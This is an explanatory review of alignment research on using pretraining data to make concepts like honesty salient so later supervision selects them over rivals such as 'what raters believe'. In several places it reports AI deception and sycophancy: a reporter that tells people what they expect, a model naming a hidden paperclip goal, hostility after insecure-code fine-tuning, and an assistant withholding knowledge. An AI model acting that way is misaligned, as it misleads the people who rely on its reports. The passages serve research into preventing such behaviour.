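# Making alignment-relevant concepts salient during pretraining so that later supervision can select them

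## What it means for supervision to select a concept

Developers first train a large language model to predict a very large amount of text, then use example conversations and human judgments to turn it into an AI assistant that answers questions and carries out requests. Alignment researchers study how to make the assistant behave as people intend, even when nobody is checking. One proposal is to use the early training data to give the model clear concepts of honesty, harmlessness and doing what a person means, so that later supervision, which is sparse and often ambiguous, is more likely to select those concepts than similar ones.

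Selecting the intended concept is difficult because similar concepts can fit the labels as well or better. Suppose a developer wants a model to judge whether answers are true, and trains it on a thousand answers that raters have marked true or false. The raters mark 990 correctly and get the other ten wrong because they share a misconception. The concept "this answer is true" then fits 990 of the labels, while "the raters believe this answer" fits all thousand. A model that learned either concept would give the same verdict on almost any question like those the raters saw, so more testing on such questions won't reveal which one it learned.

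Suppose the model is then asked whether a million-line program is safe to run. No rater can read the whole program. If it contains a flaw that the model can detect, a model that learned "true" will report the flaw, while one that learned "what the raters believe" will report that the program is fine, since a rater who skimmed it would think so. As long as people can check answers, they can look for cases where the two concepts disagree and label those cases correctly. Once they can no longer check answers, they have no correct labels to add, and the model's behaviour depends on which concept its earlier training happened to settle on. *Selection* is the process by which training settles on one concept. Labels that don't determine which concept is selected are *ambiguous data*, and a *rival concept* is one that fits the data as well as the intended concept but produces different behaviour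 elsewhere.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its best-known form, a thought experiment in which an AI system guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, works out what will happen in the vault and what the camera will show. Another part, the reporter, answers people's questions about the vault. People train the reporter on scenes simple enough for them to follow, and two quite different reporters could answer every training question correctly. The *direct translator* puts what the predictor has worked out into human terms. The *human simulator* computes what a person would conclude from the video and the planned actions alone. If a thief tampers with the camera so well that no viewer would notice, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. Both reporters have the same loss (the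 error score that training reduces) as long as people label every training scene correctly, but even one mislabeled scene makes the simulator fit better, because it reproduces the mistake.

This argument establishes only a possibility. Christiano and colleagues were looking for any consistent scenario in which the training method fails, and they thought it plausible at first sight that honest answering would generalize anyway, since translating what the predictor has already worked out may be the most natural way to answer. Asking the model whether it is honest doesn't settle the matter, because a model that says whatever the questioner is likely to believe would also answer yes, as it does in the imagined dialogue in Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*.

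Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used the million-line program to make a similar point. They said people could not judge whether the code follows the user's intentions, whether the model answers questions about the code honestly, or whether the code is safe. These match the usual training targets of intent-following, honesty and harmlessness. Honesty, as Burns and colleagues define it, means that a model reports what it believes to be true, whereas truthfulness means that what it reports is true, so an honest model can be mistaken. Harmlessness means not causing harm and not helping others to cause it. Intent-following means doing what a person meant, which can differ from what they literally asked for and from what they would approve of. Harmlessness and intent-following have rivals similar to honesty's. "Looks harmless to a reviewer" will fit most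 harmlessness labels, and "looks to the user like what they asked for" will fit most labels for intent.

### The stages of training

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict how a document continues from its beginning. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out how much this demands. To continue a worked multiplication, the model needs the algorithm, and to continue a story about two colleagues competing for the same job, it needs some model of what each of them wants and believes. Developers call the result a base model.

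Midtraining comes next. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, typically shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. The model still trains mostly on predicting text, but the data shifts toward specialized material such as code, mathematics and text formatted as instructions. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) lists mathematics, coding, reasoning and handling long documents as the abilities developers usually want from it.

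Post-training covers everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example responses. In reinforcement learning and related methods, it learns to produce responses that people or other models rate highly. An assistant gets most of its recognizable manner during post-training, which is also the stage where the raters in the opening example work.

Supervision uses far less data than the training before it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. They then used about 4 billion tokens for supervised fine-tuning, under one per cent of the earlier total, followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

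### Teaching or pointing

One view of how such a small amount of supervision works is that each labelled example adds a bit of behaviour the model didn't have before. Another is that the model already has the concept, and the labels only need to indicate which of its many concepts to use.

Burns and colleagues were hopeful because they saw supervision as pointing to concepts the model already has. A model that can write complicated code, for example, should already have some grasp of whether the code does what the user asked, so a weak supervisor only has to elicit that knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) tries to elicit such knowledge without human labels. Its method searches for labels that a pretrained model can predict from one another, subject to simple consistency rules (two different answers to a sum cannot both be right), and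 then fine-tunes the model on them. On grade-school mathematics and a test of common misconceptions, this worked as well as fine-tuning on correct labels, which is hard to explain if labels must supply the concept.

A broader version of the pointing view goes by the name of the superficial alignment hypothesis: a model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and later stages mostly settle the format in which it responds. Critics reply that on many tasks performance keeps improving through a great deal of post-training, which would be odd if everything were already in place. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the dispute measurable. They define the complexity of a task T at performance level δ, given a model with weights θ, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that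 level when it has access to the model:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { len(P) : score_T(P_θ) ≥ δ }

The program P includes whatever data, prompt or weight changes adapt the model. A short program means that the model needed little added information. The minimum length can't be computed, but any program that works gives an upper bound, and programs of about 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of the tasks. Base models could also reach high scores, though getting the most out of them typically took megabytes to gigabytes. After post-training, far shorter programs were enough. So pretraining made the performance possible, and post-training shortened the program needed to reach it. This partly supports both sides: a concept may be present after pretraining and still need a very long pointer. The tasks were mathematics, translation and instruction following, so the length of a pointer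 to honesty remains unmeasured.

Teaching a model a new concept and selecting one it already has do not correspond to separate training methods. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good enough demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced by itself, and that reinforcement learning constrained to stay close to the original model may only amplify behaviour that was already available.

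The pointing view is more conjectural for values. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* suggests that values common in the pretraining text may be easier to instil, because the model only needs to learn a pointer to a detailed part of its existing world model. But the same text is also full of people stating what they believe, and Burns and colleagues expect future models to be very good at predicting what humans will think and say. If they are right, models will learn that rival concept from pretraining as thoroughly as the intended one, and which of the two supervision selects will depend largely on which is more salient.

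### Three senses of salience

Salience is, roughly, how readily later training or prompting picks out a concept that a model already has. Burns and colleagues relied heavily on the term but listed "What is a good definition of 'salience'?" among their open questions. They offered partial measures, such as how well a simple classifier can detect the concept in the model's internal activations, or how little the model has to change before it uses the concept. Researchers have since used the word, or the idea, for at least three properties, and a concept can have one without the others.

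A concept can be salient in the sense that the model represents it clearly. This is usually tested with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows that a model can represent a concept clearly and still answer questions about it badly. Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Probes separated the two groups well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in reverse order. Post-training made the answers slightly worse on average. Laubrock also tested whether the models could judge the truth of statements with and without negation. Probes scored at or near ceiling in every model, but several base models still answered badly until post-training corrected them.

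Laubrock also added 2,000 correctly labelled judgments of news texts to a fine-tuning set. The model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but were reversed on chat messages, where they matched a probe trained only on news. Even with correct labels, training had selected a rival concept that held for news but failed for chat. The chat collection had only 300 texts, and Laubrock could not publish it.

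Salience can also mean that a model favours a concept by default, so that it emerges with little or no training. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated some of Burns and colleagues' experiments on open models, describes this default as a prior. Even if the labels fit the supervisor's errors better than they fit the truth, the student can still learn the truth if it started out favouring it. But the concept a model favours may not be the one the researchers want. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) used political statements with two unrelated labels, one for factual accuracy and one for political leaning. The prompt specified which label to predict, but most methods that work without labels on the task itself recovered political leaning either way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge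 discovery* (2023) found probes that predicted the opinion of a character in the prompt when the researchers wanted the model's own knowledge, although the paper acknowledges that those probes may have tracked something simpler, such as whether two words match.

A model can represent a concept clearly without using it by default, as Wen and colleagues illustrated with an experiment they designed to fail. They counted any poem that mentions the sun as the better poem, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. Their label-free method did no better than chance. A model with 70 billion parameters can surely detect the word "sun", but nothing in the prompt connected the word with quality. Salience in this sense therefore depends on the task and the prompt, and a concept that dominates under one question may be irrelevant under another.

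The remaining sense concerns whom the concept describes. A base model can simulate many personas, which are consistent sets of traits and values it can give the speaker of a text. It may represent honesty well but attribute it to nurses and judges, and attribute deceit to AI systems because it was trained on a lot of science fiction. Marks and colleagues hold that post-training mostly selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, from those that pretraining made available. On their account, a training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Fine-tuning a model to write insecure code that users didn't ask for can make it express hostility to humans in unrelated conversations, because a malicious character is one kind that would write such code.

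Statements about an assistant can have a similar effect without any demonstration of its behaviour. Marks and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model was trained on many paraphrases of the statement that an assistant named Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model wrote in German, though its training had included no examples of Pangolin doing so. Tice and colleagues use the term *alignment prior* for how likely a base model is to behave well or badly when it plays a given persona, so one model can have a good prior for one character and a bad one for another. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the persona explains, and they warn that representations carried over from pretraining may simply be the easiest ones for researchers to find.

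### The proposed chain and its main competitor

With these distinctions in hand, the proposal comes to four claims, each of which needs the one before it:

1. Data: developers change the text a model learns from, so that the intended concepts appear clearly, often, and in connection with AI assistants.
2. Representation: the model forms a clearer internal representation of those concepts, or ties them more firmly to the assistant persona.
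3. Selection: when ambiguous supervision arrives, training settles on the intended concept and passes over its rivals.
4. Persistence: the choice survives further training and holds in situations unlike the training examples.

Any step in this chain can fail. Laubrock's models had a usable representation, but their answers did not rely on it. Fine-tuning might also select the right concept, but later reinforcement learning that rewards something else could undo that selection.

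Developers can intervene on the training data in three ways. Data curation removes or reduces text, such as stories of treacherous machines, that would strengthen an unwanted concept. Feedback during pretraining scores or tags text according to human preferences. Synthetic documents are model-written articles, memos and stories that describe how an AI behaves or should behave, which developers mix into the pretraining or midtraining data.

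*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of the chain working. Two copies of one base model first trained on different synthetic documents. One set attributed certain cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, the other to a liking for American things. Both copies then trained on identical conversations expressing those preferences, such as choosing cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards the first copy favoured affordable items in art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on political questions. The cheese conversations fit either value, and the documents appear to have determined which one each copy learned.

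Results of this kind could have a simpler explanation, which is that the added documents teach behaviour by example. A model trained on thousands of stories in which an AI accepts being shut down will predict that an AI accepts being shut down, and later supervision need not select anything. If that is all that happens, the effect should appear before any fine-tuning and weaken as situations become less like those in the documents. If supervision does select a concept, the documents and ambiguous fine-tuning should together produce behaviour that neither produces alone, in areas that neither covered.

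Both explanations can be true of the same model, and existing studies do not clearly distinguish them. Tice and colleagues wrote their synthetic documents around their own test questions, with roughly 2,800 documents on aligned behaviour for each of 2,671 questions, which is close to teaching the answers. Yet the model also improved on 1,503 further questions in the same two-choice format that had no matching documents. The improvement was already present in base models before any post-training, where teaching by example is the simpler explanation. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives some support to the same explanation, because the harmful effect of Tice and colleagues' misaligned documents appeared in cases close to the documents' content, tended to disappear after post-training for reasoning, and did not appear in more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour.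 The cheese experiment is better evidence for selection, because copies trained on the documents without the cheese conversations generalized less well than copies trained on both.

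## Theoretical reasons why a salient concept would be selected

In the cheese experiment, two copies of one model trained on the same conversations and came away with different values. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how that can happen. Let H be the intended concept, R its rival and D the fine-tuning data. Then:

P(H | D) / P(R | D) = [P(H) / P(R)] × [P(D | H) / P(D | R)]

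The left side is the posterior odds, or how much more probable H is than R given the fine-tuning data. The first factor on the right is the prior odds, before fine-tuning. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better H predicts the data than R does. If the data are ambiguous, both concepts predict them equally well, so the likelihood ratio is 1 however many examples there are, and the odds don't change. Pretraining and midtraining set the prior odds, so a developer who has only ambiguous labels must influence the odds during those stages.

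This argument concerns the selection step of the chain. It assumes that the model already represents both concepts, and it does not address whether the selected concept survives further training.

### How label errors overturn a prior

Labels rarely fit two concepts equally well, because raters make mistakes. The numbers here are illustrative and do not model gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its error. Suppose a model initially favours "this answer is true" over "the raters believe this answer" by 1000 to 1, and that one label in twenty accidentally departs from whichever concept the labels follow.

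Now the raters share a misconception and mark a false answer as true. That label has probability 0.95 under the rival concept and 0.05 under the intended one, so each such example divides the odds for the intended concept by 19. Starting from 1000 to 1, the odds fall to about 53 to 1 after one example and about 2.8 to 1 after two. After three, they favour the rival by almost 7 to 1.

A prior therefore gives the intended concept a fixed advantage, which systematic label errors can outweigh as they accumulate. Raising the prior odds from a thousand to one up to a million to one keeps it favored after four errors instead of two. The ten shared mistakes in the first section's opening example would outweigh any prior odds below about six trillion to one.

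Random errors don't build up in the same way. If a rater who knows the right answer clicks the wrong button, neither concept predicted the label, so the odds don't change. A correct label on a question that raters usually get wrong favours the intended concept by 19 to 1, so a few carefully checked cases can shift the odds as much as a far stronger prior would, as long as somebody can still check them. Real models can also be sensitive to small amounts of conflicting data. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) made 2% of the fine-tuning examples conflict with a preference that added documents had instilled, and this reversed the preference.

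It is uncertain how closely fine-tuning follows Bayes' rule. One commenter on the post by Marks and colleagues thinks it comes close under suitable settings, but that the usual settings give each fine-tuning document more weight than a pretraining document had. If so, label errors do more damage than the formula implies. Another commenter distinguishes how common a concept is in the training text from how little the weights must change for the model to act on it, which the formula combines in a single prior. Since fine-tuning is short, it might select a concept that requires a small weight change over a more common one that requires a larger change.

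The prior also affects reinforcement learning, which can only reward outputs that the model produces. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) studied this with three small language models and synthetic tasks that required combining simple skills. Some models could perform every skill separately but never produced a complete solution during training, and reinforcement learning failed to improve them. With a modest amount of supervision on combining the skills, models occasionally produced complete solutions, and reinforcement learning could then improve them substantially. The paper studied abilities, not values. If this result carries over to values, a model that never contradicts its raters can't be rewarded for doing so, and documents would help even if they only made it contradict them occasionally.

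### Weak supervision as the transfer of a concept

Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, built a similar argument into a mathematical model of weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model trains on a weaker supervisor's labels and ends up performing better than the supervisor. They treat the strong model as a mixture of K concepts. Given an input x, it uses concept k with probability α_k and draws its answer y from a normal distribution around β_kᵀx:

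P(y | x) = Σ_k α_k φ(y; β_kᵀx, σ²)

Here φ is the normal density, β_k is the vector that defines concept k, and σ² is the noise variance. An aligned version of the model would always use a single desirable concept, k*. The weak supervisor also uses k*, but its labels are either noisy or biased. Biased labels follow a distorted version of the concept, β^w. The learner therefore has to infer from the supervisor which concept to use, and rely on the strong model's competence to apply it well.

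The running example is teaching GPT-3.5-Turbo to talk like a pirate. The supervisor is Falcon 7B, a much smaller model instructed to answer as a pirate. When asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, Falcon answered in fluent pirate speech that it was John Wayne, but the right answer is Paul Newman.

Naive fine-tuning fits the strong model to such labels while holding it close to its original behaviour. If η measures how strongly training holds it there, the expected squared error for a biased supervisor is at least:

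[1/(1+η)]² ε_w² + [η/(1+η)]² ε_s² + [η/(1+η)²] (1 − α_k\*)(1 − β_k\*ᵀβ^w)

The terms ε_w² and ε_s² are the squared biases of the weak supervisor and of the original strong model. The model copies the supervisor's mistakes if η is small and never learns the concept if η is large. The last term can't be negative, so the two biases don't cancel, and the bound doesn't depend on the number of labels, so collecting more of them doesn't help. If the labels are noisy but unbiased, fine-tuning with η = 0 approaches the right answer, though less efficiently than with correct labels. When asked for words that rhyme with "instruct", the original GPT-3.5-Turbo listed several, but after fine-tuning on Falcon's answers it responded with a pirate greeting and no rhymes.

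The alternative that Somerstep and colleagues propose is refinement. They put some of the weak supervisor's answers into a prompt as examples, ask the unmodified strong model to answer the remaining training questions, and fine-tune on the new answers. Prompted with Falcon's examples, GPT-3.5-Turbo kept the pirate voice and named Paul Newman. In the mathematical model this works because the strong model infers the concept from the examples by Bayes' rule. After n examples (x_j, y′_j), the weight on concept k is proportional to

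α_k × Π_j P(y′_j | x_j, k)

and the resulting error is, up to a constant factor, at most

dσ²/m + Σ_{k≠k\*} (α_k/α_k\*) e^(−nρ)

where d is the number of input dimensions, m is the number of refined labels, and ρ is a positive number that grows with the quality of the supervisor. The ratio α_k/α_k\* is the prior odds of a rival concept, so making the intended concept more salient lowers this bound. But the advantage is again fixed. Making k\* a thousand times more favoured saves about 6.9/ρ examples and no more.

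In this model the evidence always favours the right concept eventually because of a strong assumption. Somerstep and colleagues assume that the concept vectors are perpendicular to one another, and that the supervisor's vector is perpendicular to all of them except k*'s. This means the supervisor's mistakes don't resemble any other concept the strong model has. That seems reasonable for a pirate who gets film trivia wrong, but it fails for raters who share a misconception, because "what people believe" is probably a concept the strong model has learned well. By the same formula, if the supervisor's labels lie closer to a rival concept than to k*, every added example moves weight toward the rival.

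The experiments support refinement for the kind of task the model describes. With Llama 2 7B as the pirate supervisor, refinement gave GPT-4o-mini a score of 7.3 out of 10 for content and 8.0 for style on a test of common misconceptions. Training through a chain of progressively stronger models, which Burns and colleagues had recommended, gave a better style score (8.4) but a content score of only 3.8. In mathematics, fine-tuning on weak labels often made the strong model worse, while refinement improved GPT-3.5-Turbo and gave GPT-4o-mini only limited gains. Somerstep and colleagues argue that weak-to-strong generalization has occurred only when the trained model performs better than the strong model did before fine-tuning, a comparison that Burns and colleagues didn't make. Other theorists have proved that simple fine-tuning on weak labels can work under different assumptions, such as that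 the strong model behaves well across neighbouring inputs.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by largely the same group, uses a more general mixture of concepts and finds that neither naive fine-tuning nor refinement is consistent, meaning that neither is guaranteed to converge to the right answer as data accumulate. In refinement, the strong model sometimes infers the wrong concept from the weak labels, and some of its refined answers are then based on that concept. The earlier guarantee let the number of examples in the prompt grow without limit. With a prompt of fixed length, some confusion between concepts remains, and more training questions don't remove it.

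For a version of refinement that corrects one weak label at a time, they show that the weight on a wrong concept k is at most about

p(k | x) × e^(−cΔ²)

where p(k | x) is the strong model's prior for that concept, c is a constant, and Δ is the difference between the label that the strong model would expect under k and the label that the supervisor tends to give. If Δ is large, the wrong concept almost disappears. If Δ is zero, the data are ambiguous, and the bound falls back to the prior.

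Their framework includes a consistent method, though they call it idealized and possibly impractical. It estimates the concepts in the strong model's data and in the weak labels separately, matches each concept to its nearest counterpart in the other set, and then combines the weak supervisor's preferences with the strong model's competence. In a toy version with one desirable and one undesirable persona, GPT-4o-mini learned the desirable persona without losing accuracy. But the matching works only if each concept in the weak labels is closer to its own counterpart in the strong model's data than to any other. Raters who confuse truth with a popular belief could also violate this condition, and the method would then transfer the popular belief.

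Pretraining data could help by making the intended concept more common, which raises its prior, a fixed multiplier on its odds. It could also make the concept easier to distinguish from its rivals, so that each later example can provide more evidence for it.

### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues apply Bayesian reasoning to characters instead of single concepts. In the formal version of their persona selection model, pretraining teaches a model a distribution over personas, which includes competing hypotheses about the Assistant, such as that it is helpful, rude or manipulative. Training the model to answer an input x with an output y raises the probability of the hypotheses under which the Assistant would give that answer, and lowers the probability of the others. Post-training narrows this distribution without reducing it to a single character, so the conversation can shift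 it further. They use this to explain why a prompt with many examples of the Assistant complying with harmful requests can lead it to comply with a new one.

Under the persona selection model, one predicts the effect of a training example by considering what sort of character would respond that way. For instance, training on old-fashioned names for birds can lead a language model to state that the United States has 38 states, as it did in the late nineteenth century. The hostility that can follow training on insecure code disappears if the prompts explicitly ask for such code, because a helpful programmer would also write it when asked. The persona selection model also predicts that training an assistant to deny knowing its confidential instructions will make it more willing to lie elsewhere, but training it to say it can't reveal them will not.

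The prediction most relevant to pretraining is that an assistant will draw on the AI characters in its training text. Marks and colleagues began Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal and let the model finish the sentence. The model named making paperclips as the goal, a common motive in stories of AI takeover and one that Anthropic's post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded. They therefore recommend adding stories about admirable AI systems to the training data.

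Behaviour extremely unlike that of any human, fictional character or other persona in the pretraining text would count against the theory. Yet Marks and colleagues attribute several odd behaviours, such as the claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, to limited ability in simulating the character. That explanation may be right, but it makes the theory harder to refute. A critic in the comments on their post argued that the theory could also have accommodated the opposite results. If training on insecure code had not changed the assistant's character, supporters could have pointed out that most insecure code comes from programmers who are careless and rarely malicious. One of the post's authors replied that the vulnerabilities in the training examples appear for no apparent reason, which suggests malice or sarcasm more than carelessness, and that the opposite result would be hard to explain for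 the bird names. The critic conceded that the bird example was harder to reinterpret.

In Bayesian terms, they disagreed about the prior (how many programmers are malicious) and about the likelihood ratio (how much more often malicious programmers write such code). Neither had fixed those numbers before the result was known. The critic's request for surprising predictions made in advance is fair, and researchers can use a base model to make them. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (2026) treats how much post-trained behaviour researchers can understand from the base model as a test of the theory. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) already provides some support. It found that directions in a model's activations that correspond to personality traits form early in pretraining, and that adding them to the activations still changes the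 behaviour of the post-trained model. This indicates that post-training reuses earlier characters, but not that it selects the most salient one.

The strictest version of the theory, that fine-tuning only updates the model's beliefs about the text it is predicting, is probably too strong. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the model prefers and one it avoids. In one case, the model completed the message with the result it favoured 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across many variants, its base model typically gave each result about 50% of the time. The coin flip is part of the user's message, so a model that only predicted text should have made the two results roughly equally likely. One explanation Marks and colleagues offer is that the Assistant's traits also affect other text the model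 writes.

More reinforcement learning might also change the character after post-training has successfully selected it. A commenter on the same post quotes *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario of AI development, as an example. In it, an assistant starts out with an honest identity, but later training changes what "honest" means to it until it no longer counts a convenient turn of phrase as a lie.

### When the rival becomes more salient too

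All these arguments depend on the odds between two concepts, so making honesty more salient helps only if its rival gains less. Suppose the odds are 3 to 1 for honesty over "what humans want to hear", and new documents make honesty ten times as probable relative to everything else the model might learn. If they also make the rival ten times as probable, the odds stay at 3 to 1. If they make the rival twenty times as probable, they lower the odds to 1.5 to 1.

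This is a real risk, because text about honesty tends also to be about what people want to hear. A story in which an assistant tells a manager that her favourite project will fail has to convey that she hoped for better news, because otherwise the assistant's candour would not be notable. To predict the whole story well, a model must track both the truth and the manager's hopes. Pretraining data already contains plenty of material from which to learn the rival concept. Marks and colleagues cite work that found internal features for sycophancy (flattery and excessive agreement) that are active on text in which people flatter one another. When researchers strengthened those features, the Assistant became sycophantic.

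There is little direct evidence on relative salience. Tice and colleagues found lower rates of misalignment when they added their positive documents to training data that contained no other discussion of AI than when they added them to unfiltered data. This is what we would expect if the other discussion strengthened rival characters, but the difference was small, and their tests didn't compare honesty with telling people what they want to hear. A commenter on the persona post proposed a cleaner test. Researchers would write documents about two assistants, John and Sam, who both like the beach but differ in their favourite sports and art. They would then train the model to like the beach and measure how many more documents about John than about Sam are needed for the model to reliably adopt John's other tastes. The same test could use an honest assistant and a flattering one who give the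 same answers to easy questions.

One reply to the objection is that documents can attach the two concepts to different characters. In the story above, the assistant tells the truth and the manager wants good news. A model could get better at representing both concepts and still become more confident that assistants are honest. This makes the link between honesty and the assistant more important than the amount of text about honesty. That link does not form automatically. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), values from pretraining surfaced on questions about AI risk only when the post-training data matched the pretraining persona's.

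Contrasting the two concepts could also make them easier to tell apart, so that a few correct labels on hard cases would be enough to select the intended one. But wrong labels would also become stronger evidence for the rival. If the model in the earlier illustration assigned only a 1% chance to a label departing from the concept behind it, each shared mistake would favour the rival 99 to 1, and two mistakes would overturn the 1000-to-1 prior instead of three. Clearer concepts are therefore most useful when the developer's labels are mostly right where the concepts disagree.

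The persona selection model offers more hope here, because easy cases can provide evidence about a character. People who are candid about small matters tend to be candid about large ones, so examples that anyone can check might favour an assistant that is also honest about things nobody can check. However, most personas in the pretraining text are human, and an honest human reviewer who couldn't find the flaw in a million-line program would sincerely call it safe. An honest character with ordinary human knowledge would therefore give the same answer as the human simulator.

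Marks and colleagues describe a similar case. A model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers train it to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to simulate an Alice who lies, or it could switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob would be telling the truth when he denied knowing about them, but the model would still be withholding what it knows. To prevent this, the added documents would have to describe an assistant that knows things people don't and reports them candidly. Such characters are probably rare in existing text, and Marks and colleagues recommend writing new material when the desired assistant differs from the characters found in books.

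## Measurements of concepts inside models

The Bayesian argument assumes that pretraining text shapes a model's concepts, and that those concepts influence what the model later learns from ambiguous examples. Researchers can test both assumptions by examining the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

### How training text shapes a representation

A model that reads "Miles Davis plays the" and predicts "trumpet" gets there through many layers of complicated computation. For some kinds of fact, though, a simple formula gives nearly the same result. Let s be the model's activations for the musician's name at a middle layer, and o the activations from which it predicts the instrument. Then

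o ≈ Ws + b

where the matrix W and the vector b are the same for every musician. If the formula works, the model represents the relation linearly, which makes it easy for researchers to read and edit.

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, estimated W and b for 25 kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or a person's mother, using eight examples of each. To score a formula, they used it to edit the activations for one subject to try to make the model give another subject's answer, for example that Miles Davis plays the guitar. The score, which they call causality, is how often the edit worked. They also counted how often each subject and its answer appeared together in the training text of OLMo-7B, OLMo-1B, and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J.

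The more often the pairs appeared together, the better the formula worked, with a correlation of 0.82 in OLMo-7B. Average causality rose above 0.9 once the pairs for a kind of fact had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. Whether the pairs reached that count early or late in pretraining made little difference.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that developers could adjust training data to reach such thresholds. But they only counted how often concepts appear in the data and didn't change it, so something else could explain the correlation. For instance, countries and their largest cities come up more often than stars and their constellations, but may also be easier to learn for other reasons. Researchers can use the correlation to predict where a representation will be clear, but they would have to change the data to show that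 frequency is the cause. Experiments that vary the amount of toxic text in pretraining come closer to such a test.

The study also covered only facts, which can be counted by searching a corpus for words such as "France" and "Paris". Values are harder to count because a story can portray an honest assistant without using the word "honest". Still, honesty would easily pass a threshold of a few thousand mentions, since people write about it so often. If the result carries over to values, ordinary text probably already gives models a clear concept of honesty, and added documents would matter mainly by connecting that concept with AI assistants.

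This method can also miss information that a model has learned. Given five examples, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for a star 84% of the time. Yet the causality score for constellations was only 44%, and stars had appeared with their constellations only about 21 times on average.

### When the clearer concept wins

A model may represent a concept clearly without using it. Researchers fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, to predict whether one sentence implies another. Given that the lawyer followed the judge, it predicted that the judge followed the lawyer, apparently because the two sentences contain the same words. In 90% of the training examples with this kind of overlap, the first sentence did imply the second, so comparing words usually gave the right answer. Yet a probe can recover who did what from BERT's activations more than 90% of the time.

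Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, set out to explain such cases. They proposed that the choice between an intended feature and its rival depends on how easily the model can extract each one, and on how often the training data separate the two. They measured ease of extraction by minimum description length (MDL), the number of bits it takes to communicate a feature's labels to someone who already has the model's representations. A feature that a classifier learns quickly has a low MDL. The relative extractability of the intended feature is then

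MDL(rival) / MDL(intended)

so a ratio above 1 means that the intended feature is easier to extract.

The first experiments used a small network and sequences of ten numbers. The rival feature was always whether the sequence contained a 2. When the intended feature was whether it contained a 1, which is about as easy to detect, the network learned it even if only one training example in a thousand separated the two features. When the intended feature was whether the first and last numbers matched, the network kept relying on the 2 even when a large share of the examples contradicted it.

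Lovering and colleagues then fine-tuned pretrained models on 20 datasets of English sentences. In one, the intended feature was whether the verb agreed with its subject, and the rival was whether the noun just before the verb was singular. For each dataset, they found the smallest share of separating examples the model needed to learn the intended feature almost perfectly. The easier that feature was to extract relative to its rival, the smaller the share needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the intended feature was easier to extract than its rival, models learned it even from data in which the two features always coincided.

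The Bayesian argument predicts this result if extractability acts as the prior odds and separating examples supply the evidence. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) extends the finding to reinforcement learning. But Lovering and colleagues acknowledged that they hadn't shown that extractability was the cause. They also let the classifier adjust all of the model's weights while measuring extractability, so the measure reflects how quickly fine-tuning can learn a feature. It isn't very surprising that a model favours a feature it learns quickly in isolation when another feature is also available. The result fits the earlier suggestion that fine-tuning favours whatever requires the smallest change in the weights.

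A probe can leave the model's weights unchanged and still mislead, because a flexible enough probe can learn to compute a feature that the model never computes. Probing has drawn extensive criticism, and *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) proposes treating it as a measure of which features a learner tends to use when given a representation. Burns and colleagues found that fine-tuning on weak labels can make the correct answers easier to recover with a linear probe, so probing after fine-tuning doesn't show how salient the concept was before it.

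*Learning Which Features Matter* (2020) fine-tuned versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on sentences whose labels fit both a grammatical rule and a surface pattern, such as "the" coming before "a". It found that learning to extract a grammatical feature is different from preferring to use it, and that the preference required a lot of pretraining data. This suggests that a small amount of added text might make a concept readable inside a model without making the model use it by default.

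### Predicting how values generalize

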